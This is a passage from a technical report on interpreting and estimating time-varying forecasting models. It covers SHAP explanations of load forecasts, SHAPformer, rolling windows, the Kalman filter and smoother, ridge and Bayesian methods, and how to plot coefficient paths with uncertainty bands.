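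The same example shows why the four windows' similar shares are hard to interpret. Hertel and colleagues conclude that recent information is important because a single day gets almost as much credit as many months. But SHAP also divides credit equally when the windows contain the same information, regardless of their length or which one the model relies on when it has all four. The last day's contribution varies over the week, which is better evidence that the model relies on it. The contribution is especially large in forecasts for Tuesdays, which follow a working day, and much smaller in those for Mondays and weekends. A daily pattern common to all four windows would not produce that difference.

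A separate experiment supports the finding that older load accounts for a larger share of the SHAP values in TabPFN-TS. With one week of history, the model's mean absolute error was 549 MW, worse than the simple baseline. With a year, it fell to 163 MW. Chronos-2 was already close to its best result with 16 weeks. Hertel and colleagues suggest that TabPFN-TS needs more examples because its network was originally meant for tables and had to infer the daily and weekly cycles from the data.

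The program automatically gives TabPFN-TS some inputs outside the seven groups, namely a running count of the hours, calendar features such as the hour and day of the week, and any regular cycles it detects in the series. It never withholds these inputs, but they are useless without example loads. Their effect is therefore mostly attributed to the past-load windows, and the 87 per cent includes the contribution of the calendar features.

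### Holidays, temperature and sunlight

The holiday marker lowers the forecast on a public holiday and raises it on the following working day. The effect is stronger during the day than at night, when factories and offices use less power anyway. It can be large. Hertel and colleagues plot the marker's SHAP values on a scale from −2,000 to 1,000 MW, compared with −400 to 400 MW for temperature. The marker's share of the yearly total is small because it strongly affects only a few days.

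On Sundays, TabPFN-TS relies on the marker while Chronos-2 relies on past load. On Mondays, likewise, the marker raises the TabPFN-TS forecast again but has little effect on the Chronos-2 forecast. If a calendar error set the marker to 0 on an ordinary Sunday, the TabPFN-TS forecast would probably be further off.

Below 15 °C, the SHAP values for temperature depend on the change since the same hour of the previous day. Warming since then lowers the forecast and cooling raises it, presumably because some heating is electric. In the linear equation at the start of the report, by contrast, the contribution depends on the distance from a fixed reference temperature. During a steady cold spell, recent load already reflects the extra heating, so temperature has little effect on the forecast. On 20 and 21 February 2025, rising temperatures lowered the forecast. At higher temperatures, the effect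 is smaller in both models.

Irradiance works the same way. Its daytime SHAP values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the change in irradiance since the previous day. Less sunlight than the day before raises the forecast, as expected in a region with many rooftop panels. On 20 August, cloudier weather than the day before raised the forecast around midday. Both weather covariates therefore mainly correct the forecast on days when recent load is a poor predictor.

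### The missed forecast of 7 January

In the 7 January example from the first section, the holiday marker could not fully offset the previous day's low load. The marker was 0 on the weekdays between Christmas and 6 January that were not public holidays, even though many firms were closed, so it could not show that a longer break was ending. By 8 January, the previous day's load was that of a normal working day, and the forecast improved.

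Both models also forecast poorly on 4 October, 23 December, 20 June and 23 June. Two of these dates were Fridays after a Thursday holiday, when many people take a long weekend but the holiday marker is 0. SHAP values cannot assign credit to an input the model lacks, but they can help an analyst notice that one is missing, for example when the last day's load and the holiday marker have large SHAP values with opposite signs. Hertel and colleagues propose adding covariates for long weekends and school holidays.

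### SHAPformer: training with inputs missing

An ordinary Transformer may produce nonsense when an input is missing, because it was trained only on complete inputs. For every training example, SHAPformer's training program withholds each covariate and each of the seven past days of load with a probability of 50 per cent, so the network learns to forecast the next week from whatever remains.

It withholds inputs by blocking attention, the step in which a Transformer combines information from different times or variables. The network gives each item $i$ a score $a_i$, converts the scores to weights and takes a weighted average:

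$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose three past days have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Setting the first score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero, and the other two weights become 0.73 and 0.27. No information from the blocked day reaches the forecast, and the analyst does not have to invent a load curve to replace it.

The load model has 13 input groups: seven days of past load, plus the hour, the day of the week, the month, the holiday marker, temperature and precipitation. These form 8,192 coalitions. SHAPformer uses a variant called Owen values, which treats the week's load as one unit alongside the six covariates and then divides the week's credit among the seven days.

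Training with gaps reduced accuracy only slightly. Hertel and colleagues report a root mean squared error of 265.9 MW for SHAPformer and 263.1 MW for an ordinary Transformer of the same design. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 9 MW for each model. On German electricity prices, SHAPformer was 7.9 per cent more accurate than the ordinary Transformer.

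SHAPformer took 0.6 seconds to explain one week-long load forecast, compared with 484 seconds for permutation sampling on the ordinary Transformer. Most of this speedup comes from grouping the inputs into fewer units. A version of WindowSHAP that uses the same 13 groups, but draws stand-ins from past data instead of blocking attention, took 3.5 seconds. Blocking attention therefore made the calculation about six times faster than grouping alone. On a larger network with 14 groups, SHAPformer took 22 seconds and WindowSHAP took 8, because SHAPformer runs every coalition while WindowSHAP runs only a sample.

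Training took 3.5 hours instead of about 16 minutes. The time saved on explanations makes up for the extra training time after 24 explanations if the alternative is permutation sampling, but only after about 3,900 if it is WindowSHAP.

### A test with known effects

The SHAPformer team created 120,000 artificial two-week load series to compare explanations with a known answer. Each series combines a random base level, a small effect of the month, and a daily curve that is flatter at weekends and on holidays. Another covariate scales the load up or down, and two others are pure noise. The team obtained the correct SHAP values by applying SHAP to the process that generated the series.

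| Method | Seconds per load explanation | Error in importance shares, artificial data (percentage points) | Variation in shares over five trainings, load data (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 136.7 | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation sampling | 484.3 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| WindowSHAP | 3.5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAPformer | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

SHAPformer reproduced the daily curve, the flatter weekends and the scaling effect, and gave almost no importance to the noise. Its errors for individual forecasts were about a quarter to a third of those of the other SHAP methods. However, it underestimated the effect of the month. Hertel and colleagues think this is because the effect is at most 0.1, which is comparable to the random noise.

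The masking procedure may also have contributed. The month shifts the level of both weeks equally, so even one day of past load reveals most of its effect. The month is mainly useful when all seven days are missing, which happens in only one of 128 training examples, on average. Yet half of the orders in the SHAP calculation add the month before any past load. SHAPformer may have had too few training examples without past load, the situation that determines the month's score. Training with the whole week masked more often would test this explanation.

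The way the comparison was set up also favours SHAPformer. When the team computed the correct values, they left an input unchanged if the inputs kept already determined it, which makes those values close to conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP requires the average load given the inputs that remain, and SHAPformer approximates this average because it learns to minimise squared error with random inputs missing. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling used interventional replacement values and explained a different network, so their larger errors arise partly because they were estimating something different.

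Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer is true to the model and to the data. It is true to the model in one sense, since the network itself makes the forecast for every coalition. But a correlated input can still get credit when the complete forecast does not depend on it. With a perfectly trained network of this kind, the older value in the previous section's two-lag example would get the same 0.72 credit as under conditional SHAP, although changing it would not affect the forecast when the newer value is present.

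### Disagreement about past load

On the real load data, SHAPformer's explanations rank past load first, followed by the day of the week and the hour. Permutation sampling and WindowSHAP, applied to the ordinary Transformer, put the hour and the day of the week first and give past load much less importance. The two networks' forecasts are almost equally accurate.

Hertel and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the networks learned different patterns. This is possible, because a network can work out the usual load at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday from the calendar or from last Tuesday's load. But the comparison changes both the network and the method of removing inputs, so it cannot show which caused the difference. SHAPformer also accepts complete inputs, so running WindowSHAP on it would separate the two causes. If past load still ranked first, the networks probably do differ. If it ranked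 lower, the removal method would explain at least part of the difference.

Random variation between training runs is too small to explain the disagreement. SHAPformer's shares varied by 1.6 percentage points on average over five training runs, two to four times as much as those of the other SHAP methods, so a gap of one or two points between covariates doesn't mean much.

### How strong the evidence is

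For the real data, both studies judge the explanations mainly by whether they agree with what experts know about electricity demand. This check can expose an absurd explanation, but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does with its inputs. An engineer could list the expected effects of holidays and cold weather without running the model, and that list would pass the check.

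Domain knowledge can also explain very different results. In the main text of their 2026 study, Hertel and colleagues write that more sunlight lowers the load because rooftop panels produce more. In an appendix, they attribute the summer peak in irradiance contributions to higher cooling demand on sunny days, which would raise the load. Similarly, in SHAPformer's forecast from 17 December 2019, the month lowers the predicted load and the holiday marker raises it on working days, as if December were a holiday by default and working days were the exceptions. The team had not expected this but found it plausible afterwards.

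Experiments with known relationships provide a stricter check. In *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) calculated an artificial consumption series from three real ones and gave the models those three as covariates. With a week of history and a 24-hour horizon, the covariates reduced TabPFN-TS's normalised squared error from 0.361 to 0.001, while Chronos-2's rose slightly, from 0.186 to 0.200. In another test, Chronos-2 improved relative to TabPFN-TS as the series depended more on its own past. This fits the SHAP results for Sundays but doesn't confirm the size of any SHAP value.

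Chronos-2 can use covariates well in other settings, as its 27 per cent lower error on the German load shows. How well it uses them depends on whether their future values are available. In *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026), Chronos-2 predicted a random series almost perfectly when a covariate contained the series' future values, but it failed to use a covariate that led the series and stopped at the start of the forecast. The German models had the next day's weather, so their results are weak evidence of how a model would perform with only measurements up to midnight.

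The weather data were also reconstructed after the fact. With real weather forecasts, the covariates would probably improve accuracy by less than 27 per cent, and the importance of temperature and irradiance might change. If the weather service predicted sunshine and the day turned out cloudy, the SHAP value for irradiance would correctly show why the load forecast was low, but it would not reveal that the weather forecast was wrong. An operator would have to compare the predicted weather with the measured weather to find the source of the error.

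## Estimating coefficients that change over time

SHAP values explain a model that someone has already trained. A time-varying coefficient is part of the model itself, so the analyst has to estimate it before there is anything to plot. With a single input, the equation is

$$y_t = x_t b_t + e_t$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome on date $t$, $x_t$ the input, $b_t$ the coefficient on that date and $e_t$ the noise, meaning everything the input leaves unexplained. The analyst observes only $y_t$ and $x_t$.

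### Why drift and noise look the same

Suppose the input is 2 on three successive dates and the outcomes are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9. Here are three of the many ways to account for them:

| Coefficients | Noise |
|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | −0.1, +0.3, −0.2 |
| 0.525, 0.625, 0.5 | −0.05, +0.15, −0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.45 | 0, 0, 0 |

Every row reproduces the outcomes exactly, so we cannot tell from the data alone which is right. A fourth date would not help, because it would add a fourth unknown coefficient. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Every usable method solves it by restricting how the coefficient may move, so the plotted path partly reflects that restriction.

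Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, demonstrates the problem on 500 quarters of simulated data. The simulated Phillips curve, which relates inflation to how far output is above or below its normal level, has a slope that falls smoothly from 0.45 to 0.15. An equation with constant coefficients explained 66.9 per cent of the variance of inflation, and one with a coefficient path close to the true one explained 69.6 per cent. When the coefficients could move almost freely, the equation explained 99.5 per cent, but the estimated slope swung between −0.3 and 1.0. A near-perfect fit is a warning sign because it usually means that the coefficients have been fitted to noise.

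### Rolling windows and kernel weights

The simplest restriction is to treat the coefficient as constant within a rolling window. The analyst fits an ordinary regression to the latest $W$ observations, records the coefficient, moves the window forward by one date and repeats.

Lengthening the window makes the estimated path less noisy but delays it, because each estimate describes roughly the middle of its window. In the first section's example, the temperature coefficient drifts from −20 to −35 over a decade, or 1.5 a year. At the end of the decade, a two-year window would give about −33.5 instead of −35. Centring the window on each date removes the delay, but requires a year of data after that date.

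In Vansteenberghe's simulation, the typical error of the estimated slope was 0.081 with a window of 40 quarters, 0.062 with 80 and 0.085 with 160. On real data the true slope is unknown, so an analyst can't compare windows this way.

A rolling window also weights all observations inside it equally and ignores the rest. If a faulty meter distorts one week of data, coefficients estimated over a one-year window shift when that week enters the window and again a year later when it leaves, although nothing happened on the second date. Weights that decline gradually, such as exponential weights, avoid the second shift. If each observation counts 99 per cent as much as the one after it, the effective window is about 100 observations.

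Kernel methods weight observations on both sides of a date. Zhang and Wu (2012), in *Inference of Time-Varying Regression Models*, estimate the coefficient at time $s$, measured as a fraction of the sample, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[y_i - x_i a - x_i c\,(i/n - s)\big]^2\, K\!\left(\frac{i/n - s}{h}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the coefficient at time $s$ and $c$ is its rate of change. The kernel $K$ determines how observations are weighted, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the window around $s$. With one common kernel, $K(v) = \tfrac{3}{4}(1 - v^2)$, an observation halfway to the edge of the window has three quarters of the weight of one at the centre, and the weight falls to zero at the edge. Because the method fits a straight line to the coefficient within each window, it follows a steady drift without bias but flattens peaks and troughs.

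Zhang and Wu suggest $h = n^{-1/5}$ as a simple choice. For ten years of daily data this is 0.19, so each estimate uses almost two years of data on either side. The rule depends only on the number of observations, so it gives the same bandwidth whether the coefficient is steady or changes every winter. At the end of the sample, half of the kernel has no data, so the latest coefficient, which a forecaster needs most, is the least certain. The theory assumes that the coefficient changes smoothly, without sudden jumps.

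### A random-walk coefficient and the Kalman filter

Instead of choosing a window, an analyst can assume that the coefficient follows a random walk:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + u_t$$

Each step $u_t$ is random and averages zero. The step variance $q$ controls how far the coefficient tends to move between dates. If $q$ is zero, the coefficient is constant.

The Kalman filter estimates such a coefficient one date at a time. It carries forward an estimate $b$ and a variance $P$ that measures the uncertainty of the estimate. On each new date it first adds the step variance to $P$, because the coefficient may have moved. It then compares the outcome with its forecast $x_t b$ and corrects the estimate by a share of the forecast error. That share is the gain:

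$$K_t = \frac{P x_t}{x_t^2 P + r} \qquad\qquad b_{\text{new}} = b + K_t\,(y_t - x_t b)$$

where $r$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose the previous estimate is 0.5 with a variance of 0.03, the step variance is 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.16. The uncertainty rises to 0.04. The new input is 2, so the filter forecasts an outcome of 1.0, but the actual outcome is 1.4. The gain is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, and the estimate rises by 0.25 × 0.4 to 0.6. The variance falls to $(1 - K_t x_t)P = 0.02$.

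With a step variance of 0.09 instead, the uncertainty rises to 0.12, the gain is 0.375 and the new estimate is 0.65. A coefficient of 0.7 would fit the outcome exactly, so the filter moves halfway from 0.5 to 0.7 in the first case and three quarters of the way in the second. The same observation produces a bump that is 50% higher in the second path.

The gain also depends on the input. If $x_t$ is zero, the gain is zero, because the outcome contains no information about the coefficient. The coefficient on a holiday marker therefore gets almost all of its updates on holidays. Its path is nearly flat between holidays, but that does not show that the holiday effect was stable during that time.

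Analysts usually estimate the step variance by maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable. Vansteenberghe warns of a "pile-up problem", where the estimated step variance is often exactly zero when the true drift is modest. The estimated path is then a horizontal line even though the true coefficient has moved.

### Filtered and smoothed estimates

The Kalman filter gives filtered estimates, which use data only up to the date they describe. The Kalman smoother then works backwards from the last date and revises each estimate in the light of what came later:

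$$b_t^{\text{smooth}} = b_t + \frac{P_t}{P_t + q}\,\big(b_{t+1}^{\text{smooth}} - b_t\big)$$

Suppose the example continues for one more date, with an input of 2 and an outcome of 0.92. With the small step variance, the filter lowers its estimate from 0.6 to 0.54. The smoother then lowers the first date's estimate to 0.56, two thirds of the way from 0.6 to 0.54.

| | Step variance 0.01 | Step variance 0.09 |
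|---|---|---|
| Gain on the first date | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Filtered estimate, first date | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Filtered estimate, second date | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Smoothed estimate, first date | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Smoothed estimates are better for describing history because they use more data, but filtered estimates are the right ones for judging what a forecaster could have known at the time. A plot that isn't labeled as smoothed or filtered can mislead, since a smoothed path may turn before the event that caused the turn.

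Vansteenberghe simulated a slope that dropped abruptly from 0.45 to 0.10. The random walk assumes many small steps rather than a single large one, so the smoothed path spread the drop over roughly a decade on each side and began to fall years before the break. A short rolling window reached the new level within one window length, although its path was noisier. If the analyst suspects a sudden change, such as one caused by a new tariff or currency, it is better to estimate the date of the break directly.

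### The same path as a ridge regression

The Kalman smoother has an equivalent that needs no filtering. Goulet Coulombe (2018), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, shows that the smoothed path of a random-walk coefficient minimises

$$\sum_{t}(y_t - x_t b_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_{t}(b_t - b_{t-1})^2$$

The first sum measures how badly the path fits the data, and the second penalises movement. The penalty $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by the step variance, apart from a scaling factor when there are several coefficients. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.16 / 0.01 = 16 with the small step variance and about 1.8 with the large one. When a term for the starting estimate is added to the two sums, the minimum is at 0.56 and 0.54, which are the smoother's values for the two dates.

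Ridge regression is ordinary regression with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. Goulet Coulombe puts the problem in this form by replacing each $b_t$ with a starting value plus all the steps up to date $t$. Each step then becomes the coefficient of a new input, which is zero before the step's date and equal to the original input from then on. Standard ridge software can estimate all the steps at once, and adding them cumulatively to the starting value gives the path. Vansteenberghe computed one path both ways, and the results differed by at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

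The method's main practical benefit is in choosing $\lambda$, which controls how much the coefficients may move. The analyst hides a block of consecutive dates, estimates the path from the rest, predicts the hidden outcomes, and repeats this for other blocks and other values of $\lambda$. The analyst then uses the value with the smallest prediction error. The method is also fast, because the largest matrix to invert has only one row per date. Goulet Coulombe used it to estimate about 4,600 time-varying coefficients for Canada. In these estimates, changes in monetary policy had a much larger long-run effect on inflation from the 1990s, when the central bank adopted an inflation target, and a milder effect on output and unemployment.

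In Vansteenberghe's simulation, ridge regression had a typical slope error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best rolling window. Part of this advantage probably comes from hindsight, because the ridge path also uses later data, while the rolling windows use only past data. When both methods forecast inflation one quarter ahead from past data alone, their errors were almost equal (0.297 and 0.299). A regression on all past data with equal weights had an error of 0.310. A more accurate path is therefore useful mainly for learning how the relation changed.

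Choosing $\lambda$ by prediction makes the coefficient paths nearly flat in large models. With many inputs, even small movements in every coefficient add up to a lot of noise, so the penalty that gives the best predictions is high. The flatness then reflects the size of the model as much as the stability of the economy.

A single penalty also makes all coefficients equally free to move. Goulet Coulombe's two-stage version measures how much each coefficient moved in a first fit, then penalises the steadier ones more heavily in a second. In the simulation, only the slope really changed. Its relative step size after the first stage was the largest, at 1.43, compared with 1.15 for the intercept and 0.61 for the coefficient on past inflation. The results did not clearly show that the intercept was constant.

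### Priors that pull a path towards a constant

Bayesian methods handle the same problem with a prior, a probability distribution that states which values are plausible before the data come in. Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework*, write each coefficient as

$$b_t = b + s\,w_t$$

where $b$ is a constant, $w_t$ is a random walk whose steps have a variance of 1, and $s$ scales its movement. If $s$ is zero, the coefficient is constant, so the question of whether it moves becomes a question about one number.

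The prior on $s$ matters a great deal. The inverse gamma distribution, a popular choice for the step variance $s^2$, gives almost no probability to values near zero, so it builds some movement into every path. Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter use a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak pulls $s$ towards zero when there is little evidence of movement, while the tails allow for coefficients that clearly move. A similar prior on $b$ pulls constant coefficients towards zero. The analyst can then sort the inputs by whether they have a changing effect, a steady effect or no effect.

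In an application to shares in the German DAX index, the model had 406 coefficients that could have varied, but only a small fraction did. Letting the others drift would have made all the estimates less precise. A prior can also shrink variation too much, and Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter criticise an earlier prior, the Bayesian Lasso, for flattening coefficients that do change. A flat path from a model with this kind of prior means that the evidence for movement was too weak to overcome the prior.

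### The dispute over US inflation

Everything so far assumes that the noise is equally large at all times. Economists argued for years about what happens when its size changes. In *Evolving Post-World War II U.S. Inflation Dynamics*, Cogley and Sargent (2002) fitted a model with drifting coefficients but a constant variance of shocks. They found some evidence that inflation had become less persistent, meaning that it returned to its trend faster after a shock.

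Christopher Sims replied that such a model can overstate the drift. In the Kalman example, suppose the standard deviation of the noise has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, so that its variance has risen from 0.16 to 0.64. The correct gain is then 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.1, and the estimate should rise from 0.5 to 0.54. A filter that still uses the old variance raises it to 0.6. In a turbulent decade this happens repeatedly, and the estimated path swings widely even though the coefficient may hardly have moved. Stock, in *Comment*, called the paper provocative and innovative but doubted that the evidence for changing persistence was statistically significant.

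Cogley and Sargent answered Sims with *Drifts and volatilities*, which lets the shock variance change as well. The shocks were much larger in the late 1970s than at other times, so Sims had identified a real omission. Even with this change to the model, persistence rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Cogley and Sargent also examined the statistical tests that had failed to reject constant coefficients. All but one had little chance of detecting the kind of drift in their model, and the remaining test did reject constancy.

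In 2005, Giorgio Primiceri also allowed for both kinds of change and found that the economy's response to a monetary policy shock of a given size had barely changed since the war. In 2006, Sims and Tao Zha argued that changes in the shock variances accounted for most of the variation. These results are compatible with a change in persistence, because persistence and the response to a policy shock are different combinations of the coefficients. In *Inflation-Gap Persistence in the U.S.*, Cogley, Primiceri and Sargent later confirmed the earlier finding that persistence rose until the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker brought inflation down in the early 1980s, and fell afterwards.

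The case for changing variance is the stronger of the two, but persistence probably drifted somewhat as well. A model that allows both still has to restrict how fast each can change, so the identification problem remains. If the variance can jump freely, the model can treat a real change in a coefficient as a run of large shocks. QuantEcon's *Drifts and Volatilities*, an online lecture with code, refits the model on the original data through 2000, and a companion lecture adds the next 25 years. Readers can use them to see how much the estimated paths depend on the assumptions.

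### Coefficients from a neural network

A neural network can also produce the coefficients. Kopeć, Przybyłowicz and Wiącek (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Estimation of Time-Dependent Parameters in AR(p) Processes*, published in July, use the equation

$$y_t = c_t + \phi_t\,y_{t-1} + e_t$$

A small network takes the date as its input and returns three numbers: the intercept $c_t$, the coefficient $\phi_t$ on the previous value and the noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the sum over all dates of

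$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma_t^2 + \frac{(y_t - c_t - \phi_t\,y_{t-1})^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The second term is small when the equation fits well or the stated variance is large, and the first term penalises a large variance. The forecast still comes from the linear equation. A random forest can also generate the coefficients, using economic conditions instead of the date.

The network still needs a restriction, because with enough freedom it could fit every outcome exactly and shrink the variance towards zero. The size of the network and the length of training provide this restriction, but their effect on the path is harder to judge than the effect of a window or a step variance. The intercept $c_t$ and the coefficient $\phi_t$ can also offset each other. If the previous value is 7.5, raising $\phi_t$ by 0.1 and lowering $c_t$ by 0.75 leaves the forecast unchanged.

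Kopeć and colleagues tested the method on two artificial series of 100 values, in which $\phi_t$ moved between −0.1 and 0.2. The mean squared error of the estimated $\phi_t$ was 0.0032 with normally distributed noise and 0.0014 with Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. The best constant estimate would have had an error of about 0.011, so the network recovered much of the movement. For the series with normal noise, they tuned the network's settings by hand after an automatic search gave a poor estimate of the variance. For the Laplace series, they chose the settings by comparing the network's estimates with the true values, which are unknown in real data. The results therefore show how accurate the network can be with well-chosen settings, but not how to choose them.

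Kopeć and colleagues also applied the method to daily electricity prices. After training on 81 days with Laplace noise, the network was off by 3.2 one day ahead and 59.8 two days ahead. After 995 days, the errors were 36.0 and 15.2. Each figure comes from a single forecast, and the researchers call for a longer test against standard models. They also calculate forecast ranges as if the estimated coefficients were exact, which makes the ranges too narrow.

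A network whose only input is the date has another weakness in forecasting. It has to extend its coefficient curve to a date outside its training data, where nothing in the training determines the curve's direction. A random-walk model uses today's estimate as its forecast of tomorrow's coefficient.

### Learned rates in scientific models

In many scientific models, the changing coefficient is a rate with a physical meaning. Arık, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, started from an epidemic model that divides the population into groups such as susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Fixed rates normally determine how many people move from one group to the next each day. Arık and colleagues let each rate depend on covariates such as mobility and school closures:

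$$\text{rate}_t = L + (U - L)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

where $z_t$ is a weighted sum of the covariates plus a constant, and $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest values allowed. For the contagion rate these limits are 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 gives a rate of 0.5 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The weights stay fixed, and the rate changes only when the covariates do.

This restriction was necessary because most infections went unrecorded. A high contagion rate with few hidden cases can produce the same number of deaths as a low rate with many. Arık and colleagues also penalised implausibly fast spread and large constants for individual places. Without the penalty on the constants, the model relied on them more than on the covariates and forecast less well.

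Learning the rates from covariates reduced the average error in forecast deaths per US state for three forecast dates in May and June 2020. The error fell from 69 to 33 for the first date and from 37 to 24 for the second, but only from 29 to 27 for the third. The learned weights had plausible signs, with mobility raising contagion and bans on gatherings lowering it. But many such measures began at about the same time, so the individual weights are only a rough guide to the effect of each one.

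*Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning* (Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi, February 2026) presents a method that also learns the equation. It starts with a long list of candidate terms, such as the product of two populations, and selects a few using a regression that sets small coefficients to zero. It then re-estimates the most important coefficients in successive windows of one to four weeks and keeps the others fixed. A random forest predicts the changing coefficients from temperature, humidity, rain and wind, and the equation turns these predictions into a forecast.

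The table compares this method with the same kind of equation using fixed coefficients. Errors are percentages of each series' range. The forecasts cover 30 days, or five monthly values for the cyanobacteria.

| Series | Fit, fixed | Fit, varying | Forecast, fixed | Forecast, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people (simulated) | 29.9 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Food resource (simulated) | 31.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
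| Methane near oil-sands ponds | 9.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 12.0 |
| Cyanobacteria in lakes | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

In the simulation in the second row, the rates were constant, yet letting the coefficients vary cut the error of the fit from 31.1 to 2.5 per cent without improving the forecast. The estimated movement must have made up for something else, such as noise or a missing term in the equation. An analyst who saw only the fit would have concluded that the rates had changed.

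The epidemic simulation has a different weakness. Chakraborty and colleagues made its transmission rate follow regular waves and generated the weather separately, so there was no real relation between the two for the forest to learn. The lower forecast error is therefore not evidence that weather can predict a changing rate. The methane result is better evidence because the gas and weather measurements are both real and the error fell by half.

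Chakraborty and colleagues summarise their forecast error as below 6 per cent up to a month ahead. That figure matches the results they got with the window lengths and numbers of varying coefficients that worked best on the test data. When they chose these settings from earlier data, as a forecaster would have to, the errors for the epidemic and the gases were 10 to 12 per cent.

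## Plotting and reading each coefficient

The same coefficient path can appear to change dramatically on one plot and stay flat on another, depending on how the analyst draws it. The load equation from the first section is a good test case because its coefficients differ widely in size: 0.6 and 0.3 on past load, −20 on temperature and −1,200 on the holiday marker.

### Building the figure

Each parameter needs its own panel, because on a shared axis from −1,200 to 0, a drift in the temperature coefficient from −20 to −35 takes up about one per cent of the height. The intercept needs one too, because a rise in the intercept can offset a fall in another coefficient.

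Every panel also needs a unit, such as megawatts per degree Celsius. To compare panels, the analyst can multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input. If temperature has a standard deviation of 8 °C and yesterday's load one of 1,000 MW, the standardised coefficients are −160 MW and 600 MW. Each input's standard deviation must stay the same throughout the figure. If the program recalculates it in every rolling window, mild winters that lower temperature's standard deviation from 8 to 6 °C will change the standardised coefficient from −160 to −120 MW, even though consumers respond to each degree as before.

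Plotting software usually stretches the axis to fit the data, so a path between −20.3 and −19.8 fills its panel as fully as one between −35 and −20. An uncertainty band shows whether such a movement is large relative to the estimate's standard error. In the Kalman filter example, the estimate rose from 0.5 to 0.6 with a variance of 0.02. The standard error is 0.14, so a 90 per cent band runs from 0.37 to 0.83. Without the band, the plot would show only a rise of a fifth, and readers could not see that the old value of 0.5 is still plausible.

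A horizontal line at the constant coefficient, estimated by ordinary regression on the same data, gives the reader a baseline for the path and can show when a constant is a poor summary. Suppose a coefficient is −0.4 on a quarter of the dates and −0.2 on the rest. If the input varies equally in both periods, the constant estimate is about −0.25, which is wrong on every date.

A vertical line should mark where the training data end, because the path to its right is a forecast. The forecast for a random-walk coefficient is a horizontal line, which a reader who missed the mark could take for stability. The figure should also be labeled as showing filtered or smoothed estimates, so that readers do not mistake smoothed estimates, which use later data, for forecasts.

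### Why bands for single dates do not test a path

Most plots use pointwise bands. A 90 per cent band of this kind contains the true coefficient nine times in ten at any one date, but it is much less likely to contain the whole path. If ten dates are far enough apart for their errors to be unrelated, the chance that the band contains the true value at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. So even if the coefficient never moved, a reader who looks for any date at which the band excludes its constant value will find one about two times in three.

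The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the permitted error rate among the dates. For ten dates and an overall level of 90 per cent, each date gets a 99 per cent band, which extends 2.58 standard errors either way instead of 1.64. For 100 dates, it extends 3.29. These bands are wider than necessary when neighbouring estimates share most of their data. Bootstrapping, which repeats the estimation on resampled data, can give narrower bands. The analyst records the largest standardised deviation across the dates in each repetition, then uses the 90th percentile of these maxima as the number of standard errors the band extends either way.

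Pointwise bands can also hide a real change. Suppose the estimates at two dates are 0.5 and 0.7, each with a 90 per cent band of ±0.2. The bands overlap, and if the errors are uncorrelated, the rise of 0.2 is only 1.2 times its standard error. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because both estimates depend on the same uncertain overall level, the rise is 3.7 times its standard error. To test a change between two dates, the analyst should calculate the difference within each bootstrap repetition and plot it with its own band.

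Letting a coefficient vary over time may not improve forecasts, even when its plotted path clearly moves. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) compares versions of an economic model with and without time-varying coefficients and shock variances, over 116 quarters from 1991 to 2019. The estimates favoured the time-varying version, but the 90 per cent Bonferroni band ran from a loss of 14.4 per cent to a gain of 18 per cent.

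### Correlated inputs and opposite paths

Suppose a load model uses temperatures from two nearby weather stations, and the two temperature series have a correlation of 0.95. The estimated coefficients are −5 and −15 in one year and −14 and −6 in the next. Plotting them separately would make it look as if consumers had started responding more to one station's weather and less to the other's, even though the coefficients sum to −20 in both years.

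This happens because the data determine the sum of the two coefficients far more precisely than how that sum is divided between them. In an ordinary regression on two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.95, the errors of the two coefficients have a correlation of −0.95, so when one estimate is too high, the other is usually too low. Each coefficient's standard error is 3.2 times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs, but the standard error of the sum is about the same as that of a single coefficient with uncorrelated inputs.

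The pointwise bands in the two panels would be wide, but they would not show that the errors offset each other. An extra panel that plots the sum of the coefficients with its own band would show this. For lags of the same series, this sum is a common measure of persistence. Opposite movements can also be real, for instance if the population shifts from one town to the other, so the analyst should also plot the difference between the coefficients with a band.

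### Macroeconomic Random Forest

Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, presents a figure with most of these elements. The method behind it, Macroeconomic Random Forest (MRF), keeps a short linear equation but lets a random forest set its coefficients:

$$y_t = X_t\beta_t + \epsilon_t \qquad\qquad \beta_t = \mathcal{F}(S_t)$$

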